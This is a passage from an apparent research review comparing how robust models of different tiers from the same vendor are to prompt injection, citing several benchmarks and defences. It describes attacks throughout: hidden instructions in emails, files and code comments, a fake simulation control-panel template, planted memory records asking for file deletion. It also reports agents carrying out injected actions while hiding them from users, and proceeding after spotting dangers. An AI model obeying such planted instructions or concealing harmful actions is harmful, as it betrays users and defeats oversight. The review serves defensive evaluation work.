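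Test results can also be missing for top-tier models. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were not in the prize contest because Anthropic had withdrawn them under a US export control order. In July, Anthropic was still setting up the equivalent contest for Opus 5.

Google's tiers are the hardest to compare from these reports. VentureBeat reports that Google's card for Gemini 3 gives no absolute attack success rates. Anthropic's cards include Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but the benchmark's attacks come from a competition in which people attacked the Pro model, which makes it look worse than models that were not in the competition. The two models are also from different generations, so even a fair comparison would not isolate the effect of tier.

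### When the test or the model changes

Vendors revise their tests, which makes it hard to follow a tier over time. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives that model's attack success rates on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark as 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. That benchmark used different scenarios and attacks from the one on which Opus 5 scored 2.0%, so the drop from 33.6% does not show that Anthropic cut the risk by a factor of 17. Anthropic has since retired the older benchmark because its recent models scored too well on it to be distinguished.

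Even a small revision can reverse the order of two siblings. Anthropic gives coding agents 61 malicious requests, such as writing malware, and records how often they refuse. In June it reported refusal rates of 95.24% for Opus 4.8 and 92.37% for Sonnet 5. In July, after it had updated the evaluation, the figure for Opus 4.8 was 89.42% and the one for Sonnet 5 was still 92.37%. Anyone who compared the two models in June would have picked Opus as the safer one, and anyone who did so 24 days later would have picked Sonnet. (Over the same period, the rate at which Opus 4.8 helped with legitimate requests rose from 94.84% to 99.82%, so the new version of the test probably treats borderline cases differently.)

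The vendor also chooses which tests to run and which results to publish. Anthropic has published many unflattering numbers, including the 83.2% for Haiku 4.5 and the 29.7% for Mythos 5, so it isn't simply hiding bad results. But the Haiku 4.5 figure appears in the summary for its replacement, where it makes the new model look good. A team choosing a model in July would have found that figure the most useful in the comparison.

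A model's name may not identify the version that the vendor tested. On 6 August 2026, OpenAI released new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna in ChatGPT but kept the July versions in Codex, its coding tool, and in ChatGPT Work. The old and new versions have the same names, and OpenAI tells them apart by month. The scores in the original GPT-5.6 card are for the July versions, so a team has to find out which version its agent uses before using those scores to compare tiers.

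## Independent tests of several models from one vendor

Several groups of outside researchers have run the same test on two or more models from one vendor. They have less of a stake than the vendor in how its models compare. The larger model was clearly safer in some tests, the smaller one was in others, and the two were nearly level in a few.

### The Claude 4.5 models in a public competition

The largest of these tests is the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, in which people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. It was only partly independent. Gray Swan ran it, but Anthropic proposed it and commented on its design, and several vendors sponsored it. The organisers did hide the models' names from the attackers. They asked vendors to switch off any filters around their models, so the results cover only the models' own defences.

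Each attacker saw a conversation in which an agent was partway through a task, and wrote part of an email, file or web page that the agent would read next. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took a specific harmful action and did not mention it in its final reply. In one scenario, a hidden instruction in a marketing email told an assistant to mark a message about an urgent deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The attackers knew exactly which action they needed to trigger. Real attackers usually know less, so the researchers treat the attack success rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind.

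Larger Claude 4.5 models had lower attack success rates (ASR), at 0.5% for Opus, 1.0% for Sonnet and 1.3% for Haiku. All three rates were far below Gemini 2.5 Pro's 8.5%. However, attacks on Opus still succeeded at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results.

The organisers turned thinking off for Opus and Sonnet but left it on for Haiku. If thinking helps a model notice hidden instructions, Haiku would have done worse without it, and the gap between the tiers would be wider than 0.8 points with thinking off for all three. The competition offers one hint that thinking does help. When the researchers later replayed successful attacks on Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, 30% worked with thinking on and 35% with it off. But in Anthropic's own tests, thinking made some Claude models easier to hijack in some settings, so Haiku could have done better or worse without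 it.

Part of the gap comes from what the models told the user afterwards. When Haiku took the harmful action, its reply also met the other criteria, such as concealment, 41.9% of the time. The figure was 37.1% for Sonnet and 23.7% for Opus. Dividing each ASR by these shares gives a rough estimate of how often each model took the harmful action at all:

| Model | ASR | Share of harmful actions that also passed the check on the reply | Implied rate of harmful actions |
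|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 23.7% | 2.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% | 37.1% | 2.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% | 41.9% | 3.1% |

On this estimate, Haiku took the harmful action about 1.5 times as often as Opus, whereas its ASR was 2.6 times as high. The estimate is approximate because a few scenarios used only one of the two checks and attackers chose which attempts to submit for judging. For a team choosing between the two models, Opus's tendency to reveal the attack in its replies is a real protection if someone reads every reply. Most of Opus's advantage disappears if the agent runs overnight unmonitored, because the money is gone before anyone reads the reply.

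Sonnet and Haiku failed most often in tool use, while Opus failed most often in computer use (1.1%, against 0.6% in tool use). A team that upgraded from Sonnet to Opus and relied on its Sonnet results would therefore focus on the wrong setting. The failure rates are low for all three models.

### Family, recipe and capability

Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training recipe matter more for robustness than its capability. They compared each model's attack success rate (ASR) with its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and found only a weak negative correlation (r = −0.31). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both answer about 85% of these questions correctly, yet Gemini's ASR was 8.5% and Kimi's 4.8%.

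With only thirteen models, a measured correlation of −0.31 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.3, so the result doesn't rule out an effect of capability. Nguyen and colleagues found a similarly weak correlation (−0.28) between attack success rate and a different test of knowledge, in a separate set of models and attacks. Together the two results make it fairly unlikely that capability alone determines how robust a model is.

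The claim about family needs more care than the claim about recipe, because a vendor can change its recipe from one generation to the next. The researchers replayed 2,679 successful attacks on every model in the competition and on two that were not in it. These attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro.

The comparison is slightly unfair to Gemini 2.5 Pro, since 344 of the attacks had already succeeded against it. Even if all 344 worked again on Gemini 2.5 Pro and none worked on Gemini 3 Pro, the success rates for the remaining attacks would be about 37% and 18%. Google therefore cut the rate by at least half between two models of the same family and tier. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was also more robust than Nova 1 Premier, although Lite is the cheaper tier. Knowing only that a model was a Gemini or a Nova would have given little indication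 of how robust it was.

The competition supports the claim about recipe most strongly. But nobody outside the vendors knows the recipes, so a buyer can't use that claim to predict how an untested model will behave.

### Attacks travel down more easily than up

The replay also shows how well attacks carry over between models from the same vendor. The researchers took up to nine successful attacks against each model in each scenario, ran each attack once on every model, and recorded how often attacks that had worked on one model also worked on another.

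Attacks that beat a robust model tended to work on the other models too. Only 44 of the attacks had beaten Opus 4.5, but they succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, including Sonnet and Haiku, depending on the model. Few attacks carried over from vulnerable models to robust ones. Of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the most vulnerable models, none succeeded on Opus and 1% succeeded on Sonnet.

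The baseline is the rate at which attacks worked again on the same model, which was 50% or more for the Claude and GPT models. Opus's attacks therefore worked on its siblings about as reliably as one would expect an attack to work on its original target. (With only 44 attacks, each of these rates is uncertain by up to 15 points either way.)

Attacks from Sonnet were the only ones from another model to succeed more than 10% of the time on Opus. Attacks from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and xAI's Grok 4 succeeded 1% to 5% of the time. Sonnet's higher rate may be a sign that Claude models share weaknesses that other vendors' models don't have. It may also be because Sonnet was among the most robust models in the competition, and attacks from robust models generally transfer better. Haiku is also a Claude model, but its attacks succeeded on Opus no more than 10% of the time, which counts somewhat against a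 weakness common to the whole family.

The participants may also have inflated all the transfer rates, because they could adapt a trick that worked on one model for use on the next. One participant wrote 63 versions of a single template, which contains a statement that the agent is inside a simulation and a fake control panel. Versions of this template worked in 21 scenarios and on 9 models, so the weakness has little to do with any one vendor.

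Attacks that beat Opus are worth saving for a team that moves between tiers, because about half or more of them will probably work on whatever cheaper model the team tries next. Attacks that beat Haiku are much less useful for testing Opus. Most will fail, which mainly shows that Opus resists attacks that work on Haiku.

### Terminal agents, where the order breaks down

The tidy order of the Claude models doesn't appear in INFUSE, the benchmark for agents that work through a command line. The agent types one shell command at a time inside a sealed container to do jobs such as fixing a bug or moving a database. INFUSE hides instructions in the files, settings and program output that the agent has to read. One instruction, in a comment in a training script, is to upload a private security key. The attack texts don't adapt to the model.

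The table compares five pairs of models from four vendors, with a smaller and a larger model in each pair. The first rate in each cell comes from a language-model judge that read the whole run, and the second comes from programmed checks for concrete evidence, such as a changed password file.

| Vendor | Smaller model | Larger model | Same generation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5-Nano: 8.4%, 5.6% | GPT-5: 26.3%, 25.8% | Yes |
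| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite: 17.6%, 15.3% | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 23.2%, 18.5% | Yes |
| Alibaba | Qwen2.5 14B: 20.9%, 14.6% | Qwen2.5 32B: 25.7%, 18.4% | Yes |
| Google (open-weight) | Gemma 3 12B: 18.7%, 11.8% | Gemma 3 27B: 13.8%, 9.8% | Yes |
| Meta | Llama 3.2 3B: 29.9%, 16.2% | Llama 3.1 8B: 22.0%, 13.9% | No |

The larger model did worse in three pairs and better in two. Most of these gaps are too small to support a conclusion. If runs on the same task have a correlation of 0.1, only the OpenAI gap and, narrowly, the Llama gap are larger than chance would easily produce. The models also didn't all face the same combinations of task and attack. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 799 runs and Qwen2.5 14B completed 1,960.

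The Llama results show that such orderings are fragile. In a separate comparison on 400 matched runs, Nguyen and colleagues found an ASR of 29.6% for the undefended Llama 3.3 70B and 25.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. The 8B model did better than both the smaller Llama and the much larger one, though its difference from the larger one could be due to chance.

OpenAI's flagship, GPT-5, was less safe than Nano. The researchers' reading of the logs suggests that this was because GPT-5 often took a hidden instruction for a step it had to complete before the user's task. It carried out the instruction and then finished the task as well, so a user who checked only the result would have seen nothing wrong. Under attack, GPT-5 completed the user's task in 94.3% of runs, compared with 63.3% for Nano.

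OpenAI clearly seems to have improved on GPT-5 with GPT-5.4, but how the newer model compares with Nano depends on the scoring method. Its ASR was 12.6% according to the judge, less than half of GPT-5's and fairly close to Nano's, but 19.6% according to the programmed checks, three and a half times Nano's. In a sample that people also labelled, the judge missed 24 of 60 successful attacks, while the programmed checks sometimes count a command as a successful attack when the agent would have run it anyway. The published data don't show which kind of error is more common, so GPT-5.4 could be nearly as robust as Nano or much less robust.

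The benchmark includes two Anthropic models, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, which differ in tier and generation. A spending limit, typically $1.50 per task, cut Sonnet's runs short. Without any attack, Sonnet completed only 62.5% of the tasks, compared with 75% for the cheaper Haiku. The judge's 3.2% for Sonnet is meaningless because an agent that reaches the limit before opening the poisoned file can't follow the instructions in it.

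The same problem can affect any comparison of tiers that gives every model the same spending limit, because a more expensive model can take fewer steps within it. A limit on steps, with enough money for every model to reach it, would have made the two Claude results comparable.

The logs contain a small sign that the two Claude models behave differently under attack. Nguyen and colleagues reviewed runs that ended in a refusal and found 14 in which the agent explicitly recognised the hidden instruction as an attack, 13 from Sonnet 4.6 and one from Haiku 4.5. The agent failed to finish the user's task in all 14. The sample is small and also affected by the spending limit, but it suggests that a larger model from the same vendor might be better at spotting an attack without being better at finishing the task despite it.

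Attack success rates differed more between tasks than between most models from the same vendor. Averaged over models, attackers succeeded in 4.6% of runs on an image-processing task and in 51.6% of runs on a technical-writing task. A team whose agent mostly writes documentation should therefore expect a much higher attack success rate than the benchmark's average, whichever of the vendor's models it picks.

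### The same attacks in a different harness

All these rates come from one simple harness, but most people use coding agents through products such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex CLI. To test whether the results carry over, Nguyen and colleagues replayed combinations of task and attack that had worked in the simple harness in those products, using the same model.

Only 102 of the 456 attacks (22%) worked again in a new harness. For OpenAI's models in Codex CLI, the rates were 21% for GPT-4o-mini (25 of 118), 16% for GPT-5.4 (8 of 50) and 9% for GPT-5-Nano (4 of 43). In Claude Code, 28% of the attacks on Haiku 4.5 worked again (7 of 25). The samples are too small to rank the OpenAI models in Codex CLI.

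It would be easy to read this as proof that the products make agents almost five times as safe. The study can't support that, because it doesn't report how often the same attacks would have worked a second time in the original harness. Part of the fall from 100% to 22% may therefore be the same ordinary unreliability of attacks that appeared in the competition. (The INFUSE runs used the least random setting where the model allowed it, so they may repeat better than the competition's did.)

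The replay also left out every attack that had failed in the simple harness. Some of those might work in Claude Code or Codex CLI, where the agent has different tools. So the results of a full test in either product are unknown, including whether GPT-5 would still do worse than Nano.

### Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 when the user's request is harmless

An agent can do damage even when no one has injected an instruction. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) introduces OS-BLIND, a benchmark of 300 computer-use tasks in which the user makes an ordinary request, and the danger lies in the environment or the result. For example, the agent may have to log in to a site that turns out to be a phishing page, or forward a document that contains passwords. Some tasks include pop-ups with misleading instructions, which is close to prompt injection, but most do not.

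The researchers ran each task three times and counted it as a failure if the agent did harm at least once. Sonnet 4.5 failed on 73.0% of the tasks and Opus 4.5 on 48.0%. Both belong to the same generation and had the same limit of 15 steps, so this is one of the cleaner comparisons of two tiers. The gap varied widely with the type of danger:

| Type of danger | Tasks | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
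| Misleading pop-ups | 50 | 94.0% | 44.0% |
| Leaks of private data | 25 | 92.0% | 44.0% |
| Illegal content | 25 | 84.0% | 48.0% |
| Phishing for passwords | 64 | 75.0% | 57.8% |
| Malware | 32 | 50.0% | 28.1% |
| Malicious code in a project | 13 | 76.9% | 69.2% |
| Harassment | 12 | 75.0% | 66.7% |
| Risky financial sites | 20 | 75.0% | 80.0% |

Pop-ups make up a sixth of the tasks but account for a third of the gap between the two models. Without them, the failure rates would be about 69% for Sonnet and 49% for Opus.

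Ding and colleagues read the models' logs to find out why some gaps were wide and others almost absent. Opus did better when a threat was disguised and careful reasoning could expose it. For example, it identified a pop-up as a fake browser window, and it read the code in a suspicious email attachment before deciding whether to run it. Sonnet tended to take the same things at face value.

Better reasoning didn't help where the two models failed in the same way, because they either never checked for problems or didn't treat what they saw as a reason to stop. Neither model ever read a setup script before running it if the project had a professional-looking README, the file that explains how to install it. Opus recognised that a site was for gambling but still wrote a strategy guide for it, and it read out an abusive message word for word before sending it on. These look like gaps in what Anthropic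 trained both models to object to, which one would expect models from the same vendor to share.

The overlap in failures is large. Opus did harm in all three runs on 89 tasks, and Sonnet also did harm in all three runs on 79 (89%) of those.

That number is weaker evidence of a similarity specific to Anthropic's models than it seems. The researchers drew 50 of the 89 tasks at random and also ran them on two open-source agents from other developers. If a single harmful run counts as a failure, Sonnet failed on 98% of the 50, EvoCUA-8B on 100% and UI-TARS-1.5-7B on 96%. All three agents failed on nearly all of these tasks, on which Opus always fails, so the results can't show that a shared vendor is the reason Sonnet has Opus's weaknesses. A better comparison would use another vendor's model that is about as safe as Sonnet, but the study doesn't include one outside multi-agent systems.

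Successes carry over much less well than failures. On 156 tasks, Opus caused no harm in any run. Sonnet failed on 75 more tasks than Opus, so it must have failed on at least 75 of those 156. If a team tested Opus and then switched to Sonnet, at least 48% of the tasks it had marked as safe would be unsafe.

The same pair also took two other tests, which makes it possible to see how far the gap depends on the test:

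| Benchmark | What it covers | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OS-BLIND | Harmless requests in dangerous surroundings | 73.0% | 48.0% |
| VPI-Bench | Malicious instructions shown on the screen | 65.3% | 44.3% |
| OS-Harm | Misuse by the user, injections and the agent's own mistakes | 9.0% | 9.3% |

Opus scored 21 points better than Sonnet on VPI-Bench, the closest of the three benchmarks to this report's main concern, but the two were level on OS-Harm. Many of the dangers in OS-Harm are blatant, such as a user openly asking for something harmful, and both models recognise most of those. A team that used only OS-Harm would have concluded that Sonnet was a safe substitute for Opus.

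The harness affected the failure rate almost as much as the model tier did. When the researchers put Sonnet into a multi-agent system, in which GPT-5 split each task into steps and Sonnet carried them out, the failure rate rose from 73.0% to 92.7%. This is probably because a single step, such as "type the username", looks innocent when separated from the task. In a follow-up on 43 tasks that Sonnet had originally refused, it failed on 27.9% when given the user's request again and on 79.1% when given the list of steps instead.

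Using Sonnet for both roles barely helped, at about 91%. The researchers didn't try Opus in this system, so nobody knows whether its 25-point lead would hold there. This gap matters because vendors now sell large models that delegate work to smaller models from the same vendor.

### Near-identical safety scores

The closest match between two models from the same vendor comes from a test in which nobody attacks the agent. *AcademiClaw* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models 80 difficult tasks from university students' own work, such as training a model or debugging a web application. All six ran in OpenClaw, a popular open-source harness. A set of rules then checked each agent's actions for five kinds of unsafe behaviour and gave scores from 0 to 100, where higher is safer.

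| Kind of behaviour | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | MiniMax M2.7 | Range over all six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive actions | 95.4 | 92.7 | 93.3 | 85.2 to 95.4 |
| Leaking information | 87.3 | 87.2 | 89.8 | 86.5 to 90.0 |
| Staying within set boundaries | 84.6 | 83.8 | 76.3 | 31.6 to 84.6 |
| Taking extra privileges | 92.1 | 91.5 | 90.1 | 90.1 to 97.8 |
| Installing untrusted software | 75.1 | 73.3 | 72.9 | 72.8 to 82.5 |

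The two Claude models are within 3 points of each other on every row. But MiniMax M2.7, from an unrelated company, is also within 3 points of both on four of the five rows. The test doesn't distinguish between the vendors on those four rows, so it is not surprising that the Claude models match there.

The Claude models stand out only in the row about boundaries, which mostly concerns opening files outside the agent's own folder. They score 84.6 and 83.8, while GPT-5.4 scores 71.0 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scores lowest at 31.6. Anthropic plausibly trained this behaviour into both models. Each model attempted each task only once, and Lu and colleagues give no margins of error for the safety scores, so the 0.8-point difference between the two Claude models could well be larger or smaller in a second test.

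Opus and Sonnet also worked differently despite their similar scores. Opus read about 13 files per task, while Sonnet read about 5 and spent a larger share of its actions running commands (55%, against 38% for Opus). This made little difference to safety in the test, which had no attackers. It might matter if attackers were present, because any file an agent opens could contain a hidden instruction. Two models from the same vendor with equal scores here could therefore face quite different numbers of attacks in the same job.

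Qwen3.5 and MiniMax M2.7, which come from different vendors, had the most closely correlated scores on the tasks themselves (0.73), ahead of any pair of Claude models. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that a shared vendor added only a little to the agreement between models on wrong answers to multiple-choice questions.

### Where the disagreements come from

Differences in model generation explain some of the conflict between these tests. GPT-5.4 and Nano differ in both tier and generation, as do Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, so comparing the models in either pair cannot isolate the effect of tier. Results for the two Gemini Pro models suggest that a new generation can change robustness more than a step between tiers does.

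Differences in settings explain a little more. Sonnet 4.6 appeared to lead in INFUSE because of the spending limit. In the competition, thinking was left on for Haiku 4.5, which makes the ranking less reliable by an unknown amount.

After both corrections, the results still conflict on whether larger models within a single generation are safer. The larger Claude 4.5 models were safer in the competition, on OS-BLIND and on VPI-Bench, but GPT-5 was three times as easy to hijack as GPT-5-Nano in INFUSE. Anthropic's safety training may benefit more from model size than OpenAI's does. The difference may instead come from the kind of test, since a terminal agent with full control of a shell gives a capable model more ways to carry out an attacker's instructions.

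No independent test here can separate the two explanations, because none includes small and large models of one generation from both vendors. Gray Swan's benchmark, which Anthropic used in its system card, does include OpenAI's tiers, and the larger GPT-5.6 models were safer on it. Whether OpenAI's larger or smaller models were safer has therefore depended on the test. That favours the second explanation, although GPT-5.6 is a later generation than GPT-5 and may have had extra safeguards around it. Running the three Claude 4.5 models through INFUSE, with a budget large enough for all of them to finish, would be a cheap way to test which explanation is right.

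## The same defence tried on several models

Researchers can check directly whether a defence carries over by testing both models with and without it. Few have done this with models from the same vendor, and the results depend heavily on how much the defence relies on the model itself.

### A detection prompt moved between four models

*AEGIS* (Liu, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) developed a detection prompt on one model and then used it unchanged on three others. The setting is a university course where a language model grades essays and some students hide instructions in them to get full marks. The prompt asks a model whether an essay contains such an instruction.

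An automated contest produced the detection prompt. A language model first revised attack texts until they earned high marks and got past the current prompt. It then read the cases the prompt got wrong, noted what should change and drafted new versions. The program kept the versions that caught the most attacks without flagging honest essays, and repeated both steps for eight rounds. By the end, a short request to look for out-of-place content had become a detailed description of possible tricks, with an instruction to report an attack whenever in doubt.

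All eight rounds ran on GPT-4.1-mini. Liu and colleagues then tried the prompt on 143 real student essays with hidden instructions and 100 honest ones. The last column of the table is for prompts they developed separately on each model, in four rounds instead of eight.

| Model | Attacks caught with the starting prompt | Attacks caught with GPT-4.1-mini's final prompt | Attacks caught with a prompt developed on the model itself |
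|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 8% | 84% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1% | 15% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62% | 98% | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 4% | 39% | 89% |

The prompt from GPT-4.1-mini worked better on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash than on GPT-4.1-mini itself, but it mostly failed on GPT-4.1-nano, which is from the same vendor and generation as mini. A team that moved its detector from mini to nano to save money would miss about 122 of the 143 attacks instead of about 23.

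Capability seems to have mattered more than vendor here. OpenAI's larger and smaller models differ by 69 points and Google's by 59, while the two larger models differ by only 14 points and the two smaller ones by 24. If a shared vendor made prompts carry over, nano should have done better than both Gemini models. But four models are too few to establish a rule, and "capability" is a loose label for whatever separates each vendor's larger model from its smaller one.

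Liu and colleagues describe the transferability as strong because the prompt still catches a good share of attacks when moved to other models. That is true of Gemini 2.5 Flash, but on nano the prompt missed 85% of attacks, which makes it of little use as a detector there. The size of an improvement can also be a misleading measure of transfer. The final prompt raised the catch rate by almost as much on Flash-Lite (35 points) as on Flash (36 points), but Flash-Lite still missed most of the attacks.

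With the borrowed prompt, neither Flash-Lite nor nano flagged any honest essays, while GPT-4.1-mini flagged 11% of them, so both small models were far too reluctant to report an attack. Four rounds of development on Flash-Lite itself largely fixed this. It then caught 89% of attacks, compared with 21% for the borrowed prompt after the same number of rounds, but it also flagged 19% of honest essays. After the same process, nano caught only 34% of attacks. Flash-Lite needed a different prompt, whereas nano may not be able to detect attacks reliably with any prompt, although more rounds might have helped.

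This test covers only detection. The models read an essay and answered one question, without tools or a long task. The result still matters for agents because many teams use a second model, with a prompt like this one, to screen incoming emails or web pages. If a team changes only the agent's model, the detector works as well as before, but it may stop working if the team also moves it to a cheaper model.

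### Anti-injection instructions on five models

Nguyen and colleagues tested five defences on agents in their command-line benchmark, using 20 attacks and up to ten tasks on which agents are especially vulnerable. The five models were GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen2.5 14B and Qwen3 4B.

| Defence | Mean ASR over five models |
|---|---|
| None | 58.2% |
| Explicit anti-injection instructions | 14.3% |
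| Delimiters around everything the agent reads | 25.7% |
| Paraphrasing everything the agent reads | 41.9% |
| Qwen Guard, a safety classifier | 43.8% |
| Llama Guard, a safety classifier | 44.0% |

The most effective defence puts the user's task in brackets, tells the agent to follow only what is inside them, and repeats the reminder after every command. It cut the attack success rate (ASR) by 68.6 percentage points on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the largest reduction, and left Qwen3 4B with the lowest ASR, at 1.4%. Another defence uses delimiters to mark where each file or piece of output begins and ends, and warns the agent not to obey anything between them. Both defences lowered the ASR on all five models.

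Paraphrasing did not help every model. In this defence, a model rewrites each file or output as neutral facts before the agent reads it, which should remove the commanding tone of a hidden instruction. The attack success rate rose by 2.5 points for GPT-4o-mini and 4.9 for Qwen2.5 14B. With around 140 defended runs per model, these increases could easily be chance, so it is safe to conclude only that paraphrasing failed to protect these two models. This may be because each agent's own model did the rewriting. A model that treats a hidden instruction as part of the task may well keep it when rewriting.

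The defences' effect on task completion varied more between models than their protection did. With the anti-injection instructions, the share of user tasks completed rose by 42.4 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 8.6 for GPT-4o-mini, presumably because an agent that ignores the attacker has more steps left for the user, but fell by 16.9 points for Gemma 3 12B. Delimiters lowered the share by 18.3 points for Gemma and 3.6 for GPT-4o-mini. A team that checked only whether attacks still failed on a new model would miss such drops in task completion.

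The five models include two from Alibaba, Qwen2.5 14B and Qwen3 4B, and two from Google, the open-weight Gemma 3 12B and the closed-weight Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Neither pair comes from a single generation. The two Google models had the most extreme side effects, in opposite directions, so their shared vendor did not help predict the instructions' side effects. Gemma and Gemini are different product lines, though, and two Gemini models might behave more alike.

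The figures for individual models are rough. For most models, Nguyen and colleagues ran the prompt-based defences on seven tasks but measured the undefended rate on all ten, so part of each change may come from the difference in tasks. The attacks also didn't adapt to the defences.

The study also tests Meta-SecAlign, a defence that comes from training, on another pair of models from one vendor. On 400 matched runs, it lowered the ASR from 25.8% to 11.5% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 29.6% to 7.8% on Llama 3.3 70B. The odds of a successful attack fell by a factor of 2.7 on the small model and 5.0 on the large one. The difference between these factors would be barely statistically significant if the runs were independent, and runs on the same task are not. The trained 70B model looks slightly safer than the trained 8B model here, but it was more than twice as vulnerable when Chen and colleagues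 let the attacker adapt.

### A safety prompt on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5

Ding and colleagues tested the same defensive prompt on two Claude models of one generation. They added an instruction to the system prompt telling the agent to identify and refuse harmful actions, then ran the agent on 50 of their computer-use tasks. As in their main test, a task counted as a failure if the agent did harm in at least one of three runs.

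| Model | Failures without the prompt | Failures with the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49 of 50 | 42 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 50 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 48 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| EvoCUA-8B | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |

The prompt removed half of Opus's failures and a seventh of Sonnet's. With the prompt, Sonnet failed 34 percentage points more often than Opus, with a 95% interval of about 17 to 51 points if the tasks are independent. The two models failed at almost the same rate without the prompt, so different starting rates don't complicate this comparison as they do most others of this kind.

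This is probably because Opus had often identified the danger and continued anyway, as it did with the gambling site. An instruction to refuse harmful actions can correct that, but it helps much less when a model hasn't identified the danger.

Ding and colleagues drew the 50 tasks at random from the 89 on which Opus had done harm in all three runs, which limits what this comparison can show about Sonnet. Choosing tasks this way exaggerates any later improvement, but probably only slightly here, because a task had to go wrong in all three runs to be eligible but in at least one of three to count as a failure afterwards. If Opus did harm on a task half the time, it would still count as a failure in 88% of repeat tests, so luck can't explain a fall from 50 failures to 25.

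The bigger problem is that the sample could not include any task on which Sonnet did harm and Opus never did. At least 75 of the benchmark's 300 tasks fit that description, so the test doesn't cover dangers that Opus handles and Sonnet doesn't, such as many of the misleading pop-ups. The prompt might help Sonnet more on those tasks, if Sonnet only needs a reminder to look twice. To find out, someone would have to run the prompt on a random sample of all 300 tasks, or on a second sample chosen from the tasks Sonnet failed.

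### One prohibition, three GPT-4.1 models

A system prompt that forbids an action is also a defence, and a very common one. Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, tested file-management agents that had a tool for deleting files. The attacker planted a record in the agent's stored memory, claiming some authority and asking for a clean-up. In two of the experiments, the system prompt gave the agent read-only access and explicitly prohibited deletion.

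GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1-nano are from the same vendor and generation, and all three were given the same prohibition. Each model faced 50 attack texts written by Claude Sonnet 5, with ten attempts per text. GPT-4.1 never tried to delete the files, GPT-4.1-mini did so in 5 of 500 attempts, and GPT-4.1-nano did so in 408 of 500. When GPT-5.1 wrote the attacks and the messages were arranged differently, GPT-4.1 still never complied, but GPT-4.1-mini's count rose to 120 of 500.

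A follow-up tested eight models on four sets of attacks, each in both message arrangements. Nano's ASR exceeded mini's in all eight combinations, by 22 to 80 points, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's exceeded Gemini 2.5 Flash's in all eight. GPT-4.1's ASR stayed at zero even though it could use the tool, since it deleted files every time someone with the authority to do so asked it to. The cheap models that did badly here are the ones on which the borrowed detection prompt failed, in a different task run by a different research team.

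These experiments had no matching runs without the prohibition, so they show how safe each model was under the same defence but not how much the defence helped. In a separate experiment with a permissive system prompt, mini and nano tried to delete the protected directory about equally often, in 41.4% and 39.6% of attempts. If those rates are a fair baseline, the prohibition worked on mini and had no effect on nano. But the separate experiment used different attack texts, a different deletion tool and a different scoring rule, so this is only a guess that should be tested.

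In a check reported in the same paper, with 100 attempts per condition, prompt defences reduced the rate at which GPT-4.1-mini showed the weakness from 100% to 1%, and reduced the rate for GPT-5.1 to 0%. In earlier comparisons, one defensive prompt eliminated the weakness in GPT-4.1-mini but barely affected GPT-5.1, while a more generic prompt did the reverse. Leong could not locate the logs of the individual trials for those comparisons and warns that the results are "not relied on", so they should not be used as evidence here either. The whole paper should be read with some caution because Leong is a single independent researcher, has not released the data, and has withdrawn several claims from the first version.

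Low attack success rates under a fixed set of attacks may also not last. Leong let a language model keep rewriting an attack against the strongest single prompt defence for GPT-4.1-mini, and within 50 queries it found a version that always worked. A team whose defence prompt holds up on two models from the same vendor has shown this only for the attacks it tried.

### How few sibling pairs there are

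The research on prompt-based defences covered here includes only three pairs of models from the same vendor and generation, each tested with and without the same defence. Two pairs come from Liu and colleagues and one from Ding and colleagues. The Liu study uses hidden instructions but no agent, while the Ding study uses agents but most of its tasks contain no planted instruction. Neither measures how well a defence against prompt injection carries over between agents running on two models of the same generation, which is the case a team usually faces when it picks a cheaper model from the same vendor.

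The closest evidence comes from Anthropic, which tested its probes on Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 and found that they protected Mythos much less than the other two. However, Anthropic was testing its own product, and teams can't add the probes to other agents.

In all three independent pairs, the defence left the cheaper model 34 to 69 points more exposed. This agreement carries some weight because the tasks and vendors differ. But there are only three pairs, all from 2025 models, and vendors have since put a lot of work into their small models.

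### Guardrails that stay the same when the model changes

A system-level defence should carry over more easily, because it doesn't depend on the agent's model following it. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of defence on six models. Its 580 tasks cover areas such as customer service, email and calendars. In 182 of them, a tool returns a problem such as an error, incomplete data or a hidden instruction. An agent passes only if both its tool calls and its final answer are right, so the scores measure accuracy rather than attack success.

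The guardrails are three checks that a separate model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, makes before every tool call. It looks for invalid arguments, necessary tools that the agent has skipped, and calls that serve no purpose. If a check fails, the agent receives an explanation and can revise its plan up to twice. If a check still fails after that, the system blocks the call and alerts a person.

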